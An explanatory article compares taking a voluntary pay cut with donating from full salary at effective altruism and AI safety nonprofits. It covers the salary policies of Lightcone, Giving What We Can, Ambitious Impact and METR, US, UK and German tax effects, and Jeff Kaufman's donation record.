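# Taking Lower Pay or Donating from Full Pay at Effective Altruism and AI Safety Nonprofits

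## The options, and how employers have set pay since 2021

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Its nonprofits work on global poverty, animal welfare, pandemics and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and a related group of AI safety nonprofits shares many of their donors and staff. People at these organisations could often earn more at a company, and many also want to give money away. They can accept lower pay, or take full pay and donate part of it. Employers make a related choice when they set salaries, because money not spent on pay can fund other work. Much of the public argument about both choices has taken place on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

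### Five ways to give up pay

A person who could live on less than the going salary has five options:

- Accept a low salary band. The employer has set modest pay for everyone in the role, and the applicant decides only whether to take the job.
- Ask for a voluntary salary reduction. The employer offers $150,000, the employee asks for $120,000 before earning any of it, and the contract carries the lower figure.
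- Donate back. The employee takes the $150,000 and later gives part of it to the employer.
- Donate elsewhere from full pay. The employee keeps the job and the salary and gives to other charities, perhaps under the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of income to effective charities.
- Leave and earn to give. The person takes a higher-paid job, usually at a company, and donates much of the income.

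EA Forum writers often call a voluntary pay reduction "salary sacrifice", but in UK payroll law that phrase refers to an employee swapping part of their pay for a benefit such as pension contributions.

The options differ in who controls the money. Under a low pay band or a voluntary reduction, the employer keeps the money and decides how to use it. The employee owes no tax on it, so a cut often costs the employee less than a donation of the same size. An employee who donates elsewhere picks the charity and can pick a different one next year. Donating back to the employer sends the money to the same place as a reduction, but the employee can stop at any time without renegotiating a contract. The options also differ in how visible the forgone pay is. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, lists on its website the pay its staff have voluntarily given up. Where the whole band is low,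 there is usually no such figure, because nobody has written down what each person could have earned.

### What "below market" means

Market pay is what a person could earn elsewhere, and much of the disagreement about EA salaries comes from people comparing them with different jobs. 80,000 Hours advertised in 2022 for an operations specialist with about one year of experience, at a salary of £58,400. A Forum user compared this with the £40,000–50,000 earned by a friend with two or three years of experience who managed projects at a law firm in the City of London. The 80,000 Hours salary was 17% to 46% higher. One friend's salary is weak evidence, but the same user also said that companies paid around £40,000 for a junior people-operations role.

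However, £58,400 was unremarkable compared with pay at a similar nonprofit. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, was advertising for a people-operations specialist at £56,000–68,000.

Pay can also be compared with the applicant's own best offer elsewhere. Someone who turned down a consulting job at, say, £80,000 to join 80,000 Hours took a 27% cut. People who had recruited for EA organisations said such applicants were common. These recruiters wanted operations staff who would engage with the organisation's ideas and could later move up, and those people could often get jobs in consulting, finance or large technology companies. Others in the same discussion had met plenty of early-career people in the UK for whom an EA job was close to the best-paid one they could get, and both groups were probably right about the people they knew.

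A person's best offer is also hard to establish when they never pursued the lucrative career. Someone who chose charity work at 21 may have no company offer at 30, even though they would have had one if they had chosen differently. Paying them only the going rate for their current job title would penalise that earlier sacrifice, but almost anyone can say that they might have become a software engineer.

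### Pay before and after the 2022 boom

Before 2021, many EA organisations paid close to a graduate starting salary, and some staff earned well over 70% less than they could have at companies. In an August 2017 post listed in the EA Forum's *Remuneration & salaries* index, the co-founder of what is now the charity incubator Ambitious Impact described tying salaries to the world's average GDP per capita.

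Then funding grew faster than the number of people to spend it on. By 2021, a critic of paying less than companies do could cite an estimate that the movement had about $5 million available for each active member, and ask why organisations with so much funding should economise on staff. Salaries rose, and by mid-2022 Forum users were sharing examples of higher pay. Besides the 80,000 Hours post, they cited Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, which offered research assistants $65,000 (or £52,000), and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, which offered an operations associate $100,000 or more.

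The critics accepted $80,000 salaries but worried that paying $150,000, or 120% of what a company would pay, might become routine and attract people who cared less about the mission. One proposal was to cap pay at 80% of the company rate and lower the percentage as salaries rose, so that someone who could earn $200,000 at a company would get 60% of it, or $120,000. Defenders replied that the critics should have compared people rather than job titles. Rethink Priorities also objected to using academic pay as a benchmark, because academic salaries are notoriously low and it wanted research assistants who could afford to stay.

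FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had become one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and organisations lost grants they had been counting on. Opinion on the EA Forum had already begun to turn against free spending. George Rosenfeld's April 2022 post, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, drew 186 comments. In July 2023, Elliot Davies posted *Consider Earning Less*.

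It is harder to say whether pay itself fell. In 2022 a Forum user asked for annual, anonymous salary statistics across EA organisations, which would have answered the question. The published pay rules show no general cut. Lightcone kept its existing salary discount, Giving What We Can published a scale in 2023 that put its pay above that of most nonprofits, and the AI safety group METR was offering research engineers up to $420,000 in 2024. Tighter funding may have reduced the number of jobs more than it reduced salaries, which pay rules would not show.

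### A fixed discount on industry pay

Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue, announced in 2021 that it would pay 30% less than industry. Its starting salary for engineers was $150,000, which implies that they could earn about $214,000 in industry. Under the same rule, a senior engineer who could earn $450,000 at a technology company would receive $315,000.

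The salary then depends on the industry figure, which Lightcone has based on the person's pay in an earlier job, a concrete offer from another employer, or an estimate by outside evaluators with industry experience. Its founder said in 2021 that the method for senior hires was unsettled and might come down to some negotiation. That year the founder also agreed that the rule meant roughly "30% below the highest offer you can get", excluding very unlikely outcomes such as founding a company worth billions. Later the rule became 70% of a "conservative" industry salary in a fairly similar job. Someone with one offer of $400,000 and several nearer $300,000 would get $280,000 under the 2021 rule and about $210,000 under the later one.

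A commenter warned that if candidates have to prove what companies would pay them, some will interview at companies, see the offers and change their minds. Others may not apply because they don't want to interview for jobs they do not want. The founder was not worried about the first possibility and had in the past urged people to look hard at their alternatives even after Lightcone had made them an offer, so that both sides could be confident in the decision. That is a reasonable answer for an employer that would rather lose a doubtful hire early, but it doesn't address the candidates who never apply.

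Lightcone's case for the discount rests partly on fairness. If two neighbours both want a hedge between their gardens, and one is a landscaper who normally charges $100 an hour, a fair fee is somewhat less than $100 because the landscaper also gets a hedge. In the same way, an employee who wants the nonprofit's work to succeed gets something from it besides the salary. Critics argued for donating from full pay instead. They answered that the hedge in this case benefits the whole street, so everyone who wants it should chip in to hire the landscaper at the full rate, leaving the landscaper free to contribute like anyone else. The analogy cannot settle the matter, because the donor who pays the salary is also buying something mainly for strangers and has no obvious duty to carry the whole cost either.

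The founder also treated 30% as the most that staff should be asked to give up. In a later fundraising budget, the average salary of Lightcone's six core staff was about $190,000 and the median was about $160,000. The chief technology officer, who was paid roughly $300,000, had earned more than $400,000 before joining.

### A public formula

A discount rule gives two people in the same job different salaries if their outside options differ. Giving What We Can, the charity behind the 10% pledge, ignores outside options for most roles and bases pay on the job, the location and the person's experience. According to its *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* (2023), the second salary band, for junior associates, starts from a base tied to average income in Oxford, and each promotion adds 10%. The charity then adjusts half of the base for the local cost of living. It adds £500 for each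 year of relevant earlier experience and £1,000 for each year on its own staff, up to £10,000 in all. A few roles that companies pay very highly, such as software engineering, also get a "competitive skills bonus".

In the 2023 version, the second band began at £36,958. Someone at that level with four years of relevant experience elsewhere and two at the charity, living in a city 40% more expensive than Oxford, would have earned about £48,350. Half the base would rise by 40%, which raises the whole base by 20% to about £44,350, and experience would add £4,000.

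Giving What We Can wanted staff to be able to give away 10% of their income comfortably and to work there without undue sacrifice. It also did not want money to be the main reason for taking the job, and suggested that people motivated chiefly by earnings consider earning to give. It says its salary formula usually pays more than most nonprofits do, less than a company would for a similar role, and often far less than its staff could make if they set out to maximise their income.

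One donor firmly objected to this kind of scale, arguing that a charity should never pay more than a company would for comparable work, because the excess makes the employee a beneficiary of the charity, which is not what donors gave for. A formula that starts near the average Oxford income could exceed company pay for any job that companies pay below average. Giving What We Can replied that nearly all its staff, including the most junior, could earn more in the private sector, and that it might reconsider if it began hiring for other kinds of work. The objection therefore applied to few, if any, of its staff at the time, but it would matter to a charity that used the formula for a wider range of jobs. Another donor disagreed with the objection and was happy for a charity to pay enormous bonuses if they bought results.

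People also complained that the cost-of-living adjustment subsidises living in expensive cities. Defenders usually replied that a mid-career candidate may have a flat, a spouse's job and children's schools in one of those cities, all chosen long before remote work was common. Adjusting only half the base salary is a compromise between these positions.

### Pay according to need

Ambitious Impact (AIM), formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, trains people to found charities and gives them their first funding. For most of its history, its co-founder and chief executive took the lowest salary in the organisation. Until 2026, all its staff earned about £42,000–55,000 for full-time work, with a median of £49,000, regardless of seniority or length of service. AIM had good reasons to keep pay low, since staff costs were more than half of its spending, funding was usually the main limit on what it could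 do, and the charities it founded copied its habits.

By 2026 it had concluded that the savings did not justify the harm to hiring and to staff finances. At least three times in 18 months, it had lost its preferred candidate over a pay gap of around £5,000 a year. In a staff survey that April, 47% said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88% were saving less for the long term than they wanted to. Pay had nominally been based on need, but staff did not feel comfortable saying what they needed.

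Under the new policy, the full-time salary range in London is £40,000–90,000. AIM adjusts it elsewhere by half the difference in living costs, so a city 30% cheaper than London would have a range of £34,000–76,500. Each employee prepares a budget that AIM never sees, then requests a single figure and gives the main reasons for it, such as children, health or debt. Managers do not negotiate or judge which needs are valid. They accept any request that fits the policy and that AIM can responsibly afford, and salaries are reviewed every April. Performance, experience and company pay do not affect the salary. Because tying pay to personal circumstances is unusual, AIM had lawyers review the policy before adopting it. In the 2022 debate, one Forum user had claimed that employers in the US, and probably in Europe, are generally not supposed to consider such circumstances.

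AIM's staff asked for salaries well below the maximum, although almost everyone outside the organisation had told AIM they would ask for all of it. The average salary rose by about £10,000. This is encouraging but not yet much of a test, since these staff had been willing to work there for £49,000. AIM expects later hires to use more of the range.

AIM now gives the founders of its charities similar advice, to work out what a modest life costs in their circumstances and pay themselves that. A Forum reader pointed out that better staff pay might draw people away from founding charities, because many of the initial grants could not sensibly support two founders on £90,000 each. AIM answered that founders and staff are mostly different people, and that only four of its twenty-odd staff had come through the founders' programme.

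### Matching the AI companies

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, competes for researchers with the companies whose models it tests. On its *Careers* page, it offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But AI companies also pay in equity, sometimes a great deal of it, and a nonprofit has no shares to give. In an older general posting, still among its 2026 listings, METR promised pay competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity" (METR, 2026). A researcher can therefore earn the same salary at METR as at an AI company and still give up a large part of the company's total pay.

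METR's advertised pay ranges have climbed quickly. In 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000–420,000. By December 2025 its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advert listed $250,000–450,000 and offered a $21,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate. The range was the same in its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert in March 2026. By June METR had raised it to $285,548–503,116 and noted that exceptional researchers might get much more. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advert still listed that range in August.

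From 2024 to mid-2026, the top of the range rose by 20% and the bottom by 59%. Some of the rise at the bottom may reflect a different mix of jobs, since METR merged several research roles into one posting during that time. The highest research range came in late August 2026, when METR advertised $402,048–578,583 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* to investigate security incidents inside AI companies. That job requires scarcer skills, so its pay does not show that ordinary research pay had risen again.

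METR pays such salaries so that people who would otherwise work at an AI company can afford to join. It was still short of researchers at these rates, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Donors pay most of the cost, and METR takes no funding from AI companies.

### The spread between organisations in 2026

METR also offers high pay for jobs outside research. In August 2026 its *System Administrator* advert offered $260,937–471,969 for a job managing accounts, laptops and software. In November the job-board profile *METR — Unlimited PTO Jobs* listed ranges from $153,000–215,000 for an IT systems engineer to $492,000–578,000 for the head of information security.

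AIM's London range of £40,000–90,000 is roughly $54,000–120,000 at the rate its announcement used, about $1.34 to the pound. The lowest salary in METR's November listings is above the most AIM pays anyone in London, and a METR researcher at the bottom of the mid-2026 range earns more than twice AIM's maximum. Berkeley's high living costs explain only part of a gap that size. The two employers also set pay differently, with AIM considering what a person needs and METR considering what a rival would pay.

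A METR researcher on $285,548 could give up $100,000 a year and still earn about $65,000 more than AIM's ceiling. AIM employees name their own salaries, so accepting the employer's pay there is hardly different from volunteering for less. Someone who asks for £45,000 when AIM would have agreed to £60,000 has already taken a voluntary cut.

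## Comparing a pay cut with a donation after tax

A $10,000 pay cut costs the employee less than $10,000 and saves the employer more than $10,000, because neither pays tax on wages the employee doesn't earn. In the US, the pay cut reduces federal and state income tax and both the employee's and employer's halves of payroll tax. A donation from full pay can reduce federal income tax and, in some states, state income tax, but it doesn't reduce payroll tax.

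The break-even ratio is the amount a pay cut saves the employer divided by the donation that would leave the employee with the same take-home pay. At a ratio of 1.3, donating to another charity is better than the cut only if that charity does more than 1.3 times as much good per dollar as the employer. For someone who would donate only to the employer, the cut is better whenever the ratio is above 1.

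### A couple who give away half their income

When Jeff Kaufman wrote *Passing Up Pay* (jefftk, 2022), he had recently left earning to give for a nonprofit job, and he and his wife were donating half their income. He compared these donations with asking their employers for lower pay, using an example joint income of $300,000.

| | Donate half | Take lower pay |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $300,000 | $130,000 |
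| Donations | $150,000 | $0 |
| Taxes the couple pay | $51,000 | $31,000 |
| Taxes the employers pay | $22,000 | $9,000 |
| Left to live on | $99,000 | $99,000 |

The employers spend $322,000 when the couple donates from full pay and $139,000 when the couple takes the pay cut, so the cut saves them $183,000. That is 1.22 times the $150,000 the couple donates from full pay. The other $33,000 is extra tax, because Massachusetts's 5% income tax and the Social Security and Medicare taxes applied to what the couple earned before donations.

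The ratio counts that $33,000 as lost. Kaufman agreed that taxes pay for many valuable things, but thought they were far less valuable than the best charities. A reader replied that elected representatives decide how to use taxes, whereas a donor decides alone, and that people should give this some weight even when they can legally pay less tax. If a dollar of tax does half as much good as a dollar in the employer's account, the ratio falls to 1.11.

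### One employee in 2026

Suppose a single employee on $150,000 gives up $10,000, in a state that taxes income at 5% and doesn't allow a deduction for donations. The standard deduction, a flat amount that anyone can subtract from income, is $16,100, so the employee's taxable income is $133,900. This falls in the 24% federal bracket, which starts at $105,700 for a single person in 2026, according to the IRS (2025), the US tax authority. The employer and employee each pay 6.2% in Social Security tax on wages up to $184,500, plus 1.45% in Medicare tax, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates*.

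A $10,000 pay cut saves the employer $10,765, including $765 in payroll tax. The employee would have paid $2,400 of the $10,000 in federal income tax, $500 in state tax and $765 in payroll tax, so take-home pay falls by $6,335.

How much the employee can donate for the same $6,335 depends on whether they itemise, which means listing deductions such as mortgage interest, state taxes and gifts instead of taking the standard deduction. Fewer than 10% of people itemise, according to *What the New Tax Law Might Mean for Giving* (Gose, 2025). People who don't itemise got no federal tax relief for donations in most recent years. From 2026 they can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. The deduction saves this employee $240 in tax, so the matching donation is $6,575 and the ratio is 1.64.

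An employee who already itemises, perhaps because of a mortgage, saves 24 cents in tax for each donated dollar they can deduct. If the whole donation is deductible, the matching donation is about $8,336 and the ratio is 1.29. Since the start of 2026, however, itemisers can deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5% of their income, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* explains. On an income of $150,000, the first $750 is not deductible. If the employee makes no other gifts that year, the ratio rises to 1.33. It falls to about 1.30 for someone who also deducts state income tax, because a pay cut reduces that deduction.

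In the discussion of ElliotJDavies's *Consider Earning Less* (2023), a commenter called Jason estimated the US tax disadvantage of earning and then donating at about 20% to 42%. In the two main cases here, the charity receives 23% or 39% less than the employer would have saved, which is within that range. Jason assumed that anyone above the 22% bracket itemises, which is doubtful for a renter, because state tax of $7,500 and a gift of $8,000 still add up to less than the standard deduction.

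Another commenter in that discussion thought it quite possible that some charity was more than twice as cost-effective as a given person's employer, which would exceed every ratio above. Jason answered that if the major funders allocate money well, an extra dollar should do about as much good at one organisation they fund as at another. Someone who donates elsewhere instead of taking a pay cut would then have to believe that the funders had made at least a moderate mistake. The tax figures show how big that mistake must be for the donation to do more good, though not whether the funders made it. It must be about twice as big for someone who doesn't itemise.

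For high earners who itemise, the advantage of a cut is smaller. Social Security tax stops at $184,500, so a cut in pay above that level saves the employer only the 1.45% Medicare tax. An unmarried METR researcher earning $285,548, the bottom of its mid-2026 range, would be in the 35% bracket. If the same state rules applied, the ratio for a fully deductible gift would be about 1.14. The 2025 law also limits tax relief on donations to 35 cents per dollar for people in the top 37% bracket, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *New limitations on charitable deductions take effect in 2026* (2025). That bracket begins at $640,600 for a single person, and the limit raises the ratio there from about 1.15 to 1.18. Cash gifts are also deductible only up to 60% of income, which affects people who give away most of what they earn.

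### Giving every second year

People who don't normally itemise can get some tax relief by giving two years' donations at once. Jason described doing this in a comment on david_reinstein's *Proposed* (2022), an EA Forum post about donating through one's employer. He gave nothing for a year, kept the money in a savings account, and donated twice as much the next year. He filmed himself posting the December cheques to prove the date of the gifts.

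A renter who earns $150,000, and whose only deduction besides donations is $7,500 of state tax, saves $240 of tax a year by giving $8,000 every year, or $480 over two years. Giving $16,000 in one year and nothing in the other saves $1,596, because deductions in the year of the gift come to $22,750 after subtracting the $750 floor, which is $6,650 above the standard deduction.

Bunching donations narrows the gap with a pay cut only slightly, lowering the ratio from 1.64 to about 1.57 for the employee who would otherwise give up $10,000 a year. Some donors put the combined gift into a donor-advised fund, which gives them the deduction immediately and pays charities later. Gose points out that gifts to such funds don't qualify for the new $1,000 deduction, so a donor who wants both deductions would need to give the first $1,000 directly to a charity in the years when they don't itemise.

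### The UK and Germany

British donors don't have to itemise, and most of the difference between a pay cut and a donation comes from National Insurance, the UK payroll tax. Suppose an employee in England earning £45,000 takes a £1,000 pay cut. At the rates in the UK government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*, the employee would have paid 20% income tax and 8% National Insurance on that £1,000, so take-home pay falls by £720. The employer saves £1,150, including the 15% National Insurance it would have paid.

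If the employee donates £720 instead, the charity can claim another 25p for each pound through Gift Aid, the main UK tax relief on donations, and receives £900 in total. Based on what the charity receives, the ratio is 1,150/900, or about 1.28. For an employee earning £60,000, the ratio falls to 1.19, because the donor pays 40% income tax and can reclaim part of it. In the example in *Tax relief when you donate to a charity*, a £100 gift becomes £125 with Gift Aid, and a 40% taxpayer then gets £25 back.

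Payroll giving, in which the employer sends donations to charity straight from wages, gives nearly the same result. The employer deducts the donation before income tax but after National Insurance, according to the government's *Payroll Giving* guidance. A £900 gift therefore costs the employee on £45,000 the same £720, although the agency that handles it may charge a fee.

A very small charity gains less from a pay cut. Eligible employers don't pay the first £10,500 of their annual National Insurance bill, which is exactly the amount due on two employees earning £40,000 each. A charity with a smaller payroll saves only the £1,000 of salary, so the ratio drops to 1.11.

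In the UK, an employee who gives up pay before the tax rules treat it as received owes no tax on it, but one who gives it up afterwards does, as *EIM42705* in the manual of HMRC, the UK tax authority, explains. HMRC's *EIM42715* treats handing pay back to the employer after receiving it as a choice about how to spend taxed income. If the employer is a charity, the employee can still use Gift Aid, but neither the employee nor the employer gets the National Insurance back.

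German rules can favour a cut even more for people who give a large share of their income. Patrick Gruban, a commenter on ElliotJDavies's post, reduced his salary for the second half of 2023 and expected the cut to save a mid-four-figure sum in social security contributions. He also noted that donors in Germany can deduct gifts only up to 20% of their salary.

### Sending untaxed pay to another charity

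A pay cut leaves the money with the employer, even if the employee thinks another charity would use it better. david_reinstein proposed a way to get the tax saving and still choose the charity. Employees would give up part of their pay, the employer would put it in a fund, and the employer would generally follow the employees' advice on where to donate it. Someone independent would run the fund so that managers couldn't see who gave and pressure those who didn't.

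Pay that an employee directs to a chosen charity is generally still the employee's income. Under US regulations, the value of unpaid work done directly for a charity is not income. But if someone works for an employer under an "agreement or understanding" that the employer will pay a charity for the work, that payment is the worker's taxable income, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR § 1.61–2* (2002).

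The IRS applied this rule to a similar scheme in *Rev. Rul. 58-495* (1958). Employees across an industry agreed to give up an hour's pay a day for five days, and their employers sent the money to a designated charity along with a contribution half as large. The IRS ruled that the employees owed income tax on the donated pay and that the employers had to withhold it. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-479* (1976) made clear that a generous motive makes no difference. Both rulings are consistent with a 1930 Supreme Court decision against a husband who had assigned part of his future earnings to his wife.

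An employee who refuses pay without directing where it goes has a stronger case for owing no tax on it. *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Giannini* (1942), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned the president of a company called Bancitaly, who was entitled to 5% of its profits. After receiving about $446,000 for the first part of 1927, he refused any more for that year and suggested that the company do something worthwhile with the money. It gave about $1.36 million to the University of California for a foundation named after him. The court held that he owed no tax on this, because he had refused the money outright and the company could have kept it. One judge agreed reluctantly, because he thought most of the evidence suggested that the president had controlled the money, but he accepted the lower tribunal's finding that the president had renounced it.

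david_reinstein had consulted someone with relevant expertise, who thought the proposal would work if the employer kept ultimate control and the promise to follow employees' wishes was only implicit. That resembles the Bancitaly case, but a standing scheme in which staff expect the employer to follow their advice looks more like the "understanding" in the regulation. Kaufman had heard that the money would probably count as income if the employee set the amount and influenced where it went. Jason reached a similar view, although he said he had spent only three minutes on it.

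Jason suggested two alternatives:

- If everyone at an organisation already gives at least $5,000 a year, it could cut salaries by $3,750 and match each person's first $1,250 of donations three to one.
- If two people at different nonprofits each want to donate $5,000 to the other's employer, both could ask for a $5,000 pay cut.

He warned against trying either without a tax lawyer. The matching scheme looks safer because employer matching is common in the US and everyone takes the same cut whether or not they donate. In the swap, each person gives up pay in return for something, and a tax inspector who learned of the deal might well call it an assignment of income.

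British tax rules are similar. In an example in HMRC's *EIM42271*, an employee asks for a £1,000 bonus to go to a charity, and the employer must tax it as though the employee had received it. Pay waived in advance is also taxable if the waiver is conditional on the money going to a particular charity, according to HMRC guidance reproduced in the accountants Bishop Fleming's *Funding Advisory Hub*.

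### What the lower salary costs the employee

Lower pay can mean a lower pension, which the ratio does not include. In the US, Social Security benefits depend on past earnings. Kaufman calculated that someone on $150,000 and their employer together pay about $19,000 a year in Social Security tax, in return for benefits of $36,000 a year from age 67. Investing about $2,800 a year from age 22 would provide the same income if the investments returned a steady 6% above inflation.

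That assumption and the early start are both favourable. Someone who began at 40 would need to invest about $9,400 a year at the same return. Social Security also covers disability and pays benefits to survivors, which a retirement account does not. However, these figures are for replacing the whole pension. Someone who takes a modest pay cut would lose only part of it, and would lose none if their pay stayed above $184,500.

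In the UK, a cut from £45,000 to £44,000 doesn't reduce the State Pension. *Rates and allowances* shows that employees build up entitlement once they earn the lower earnings limit, which is £6,708 a year. In both countries, however, a pay cut reduces the employer's contribution to a workplace pension if that contribution is a percentage of salary. An employee who wants to avoid this can ask the employer to keep contributing the old amount.

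A pay cut also makes borrowing harder. A mortgage lender will usually look at what the employer has actually paid, and Kaufman doubted that a lender would accept the argument that the real salary was higher. A donor on full pay has the higher salary on record and can stop giving if they need the money.

Some commenters also worried that a later employer would base an offer on the reduced salary. Kaufman doubted this would happen to someone returning to the technology industry, where even a full nonprofit salary is low by comparison and competing offers matter more. It could be a bigger problem for someone who has only worked at nonprofits, since a new employer may take the salary as a sign of how senior the job was.

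Means-tested benefits can make a pay cut more attractive, because they usually depend on income before donations. Lower pay may bring more university aid or cheaper housing, which a donor on full pay does not get. A reader who worked on benefits software calculated in 2022 that a Massachusetts family of four could gain about $12,000 a year by lowering its income to just below $55,000. Some of that gain came from temporary pandemic rules. The break-even ratio also does not count the cost to public funds, which are meant for people with little choice about their income.

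UK student loans have a similar effect. Borrowers repay 9% of what they earn above a threshold, so an employee who gives up £1,000 of pay above it repays £90 less that year. The employee saves this money only if the government eventually writes off the balance. Otherwise they still owe the £90, with interest.

### What Oliver Habryka could have saved

At the end of 2023, Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's founder, gave the organisation about $300,000 to keep it going. He also gave up his salary. A reader asked whether Habryka could have taken about $60,000 a year less during his first five years there, and estimated that he had paid $50,000–100,000 in income tax on the money he later gave back.

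Habryka replied that better planning would have saved some money, but less than the reader thought. His salary had averaged about $70,000, so a $60,000 cut would have left him with about $10,000 a year. His pay came close to a competitive Bay Area salary only in 2023, and he could deduct most of that year's pay because he made the donation in the same year. A pay cut in 2023 would still have avoided payroll tax.

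Habryka's donation came from cryptocurrency that had risen in value and had little to do with his salary. Donors can generally deduct the current value of such an asset without paying tax on the gain, although the IRS requires a professional appraisal for most non-cash gifts above $5,000. If he had taken less pay and lived on the cryptocurrency instead, he would have had to sell some of it and pay tax on the gain. With planning, he could have avoided tax on whatever part of a $70,000 salary he didn't need, but he would have had to know years ahead that Lightcone would run short of money.

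## Where the forgone money goes, and how to arrange a cut

A pay cut leaves the employer with more money than a donation would, but someone else may end up spending it. Many EA and AI safety nonprofits depend on one or two large funders, and a funder that sees a smaller budget can give less.

### When a large funder fills the gap

Suppose a nonprofit needs $1,000,000 for the year. Small donors give $200,000 and a large funder covers the remaining $800,000. If an employee gives up $30,000, the nonprofit needs only $970,000, so the funder gives $770,000 and the nonprofit does the same work. The funder now has another $30,000 for its next-best grant. EA writers call this fungibility, meaning that money saved or given in one place lets another funder spend less there. If the next-best grant does 80% as much good per dollar as the nonprofit, the employee's $30,000 does as much good as $24,000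 spent at the nonprofit.

Real funders rarely adjust this precisely. A two-year grant won't shrink if someone takes a pay cut partway through, so the nonprofit can use the savings until it next applies for money.

One person at a well-funded EA organisation stopped taking a voluntary pay cut, mainly because of fungibility. They began giving seed money to people the big funders might miss. By 2022 this seemed less useful, because those funders had started to reach the same people. But the donor guessed that at least a third of the value came from encouraging the recipients and raising their ambitions.

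Donating to another charity doesn't avoid the problem if the same funder also fills that charity's gap. The cut and the donation then both free money for the same next-best grant, and differ only in how much they free. For the single employee on $150,000 who doesn't itemise, a $10,000 cut frees $10,765, while a donation that costs the same take-home pay frees $6,575. Kaufman accepted this reasoning in *Passing Up Pay*. He believed several major funders would be happy to support his work, and he liked how they spent their money.

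A reader was less willing to leave the choice to funders, since someone who works on preventing pandemics might want to donate to animal charities in case they are wrong about which cause matters most. Kaufman answered that the big funders already spread their money across causes. But as the reader pointed out, the savings may stay in the funder's pandemic budget. The funder may also divide its money between causes differently than the employee would.

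Money is less fungible at a project that no large funder supports. Another reader worried about people who work for little or nothing at such projects because the founders call the projects EA. Large funders may have looked at a project and turned it down. Staff sometimes know more than funders about how well an organisation is run, but they should at least ask why nobody else is funding it.

### Donating to your own employer

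Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for a norm against donating to one's employer, after discussions at the Centre for Effective Altruism ended without agreement. People have reasons to overrate the organisation they work for, because thinking highly of it makes the job feel worthwhile and they often have to persuade others to fund or join it. Donating to it is also likely to be popular with colleagues. The norm would give staff one less reason to overrate their employer, and their donations would depend less on a biased judgement. He also worried that managers would hesitate to dismiss an employee who donated generously, and that the employee might expect more say over strategy.

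Cotton-Barratt had once donated to his own employer but came to favour a strong norm against it, except at very small or new organisations, where staff may be much better placed than outside donors to judge the work. Robert Wiblin, who took part in the discussion, planned to keep giving to his employer as long as it seemed among the best uses of the money, since that was also why he worked there. However, the best place to work and the best place to give can differ, because an organisation may badly need someone's skills but already have all the money it can use.

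Critics of the norm said that nobody had shown that donating to an employer does any harm, and that nonprofits accept unpaid overtime. Cotton-Barratt thought that staff would lose little by giving elsewhere, because the top organisations probably make about equally good use of another dollar. But if so, the tax saving makes the pay cut the better choice.

The people in that discussion didn't know how large the tax saving was. One supporter of the norm said a saving of 20% or more might change their mind. Someone replied from memory that it was about 7% in the UK, then corrected this to 22.5% for a basic-rate taxpayer after another commenter looked up the National Insurance rates. At current rates, British and American employees who donate elsewhere to guard against bias lose roughly a fifth to two-fifths of what a cut would have saved. That is a lot to lose unless they seriously doubt their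 judgement of their employer or have a much better recipient in mind.

### Jeff Kaufman's pay and donations since 2021

Jeff Kaufman has earned to give, donated from a nonprofit salary and taken a voluntary pay cut. The figures below are from his *Donations* page and cover him and his wife, except for the last column. Income is the amount on their tax return, which leaves out some retirement saving.

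| Year | Income | Donations | Share donated | Pay he gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% | none listed |
| 2022 | $369,000 | $183,000 | 50% | none listed |
| 2023 | $153,800 | $74,000 | 48% | none listed |
| 2024 | $154,400 | $80,100 | 52% | none listed |
| 2025 | $176,400 | $142,484 | 81% | $61,000 |

Kaufman left Google in mid-2022 and now works at SecureBio, a nonprofit, on an early warning system for engineered pandemics. He and his wife donated an average of about $300,000 a year in 2019–2021 and $77,000 a year in 2023–2024. The move did more good than staying at Google only if his work is worth at least $223,000 a year more than the work of whoever SecureBio would otherwise have hired at the same salary. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) judged the move well worth it because he saw many projects that needed dedicated people more than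 money, though that judgement can't be tested from the donation record.

In January 2025 Kaufman asked SecureBio to pay him $15,000 a year less, a cut of about 10%. *Voluntary Salary Reduction* (Kaufman, 2025) explains that the couple were $9,000 richer, after inflation, than when he left Google, though he had assumed that donating half of a smaller income was reducing their savings. He was also asking other people to fund his team and liked the idea of contributing himself.

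That August he raised the cut to $135,000 a year. His salary had gone up, and his wife's employer had stopped supporting voluntary reductions, which suggests that she had been taking one too. The new cut was 75% of his roughly $180,000 salary, leaving him about $45,000. Including payroll tax, it saved SecureBio about $145,000 a year.

He gave up another $22,500 in January and February 2026, then ended the cut on 1 March because he wanted more choice over where his money went. By then he had come to think that his money could do much more good with some recipients, because a large funder couldn't easily replace it. US law limits how much each person can give to a political candidate, and charitable money can't go to candidates at all, so a billionaire can't fill a campaign's funding gap the way a foundation can fill a nonprofit's. In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, Kaufman (2026) concluded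 that candidates should be the main recipients of his giving. The couple had given $14,000 to each of two congressional candidates in October 2025, and on 30 March 2026 they gave $8,200 to two more campaigns.

A commenter had made the same argument against *Passing Up Pay* in 2022. Political gifts have a larger tax disadvantage because they aren't deductible, so the break-even ratio for the employee on $150,000 is 1.7 whether or not they itemise.

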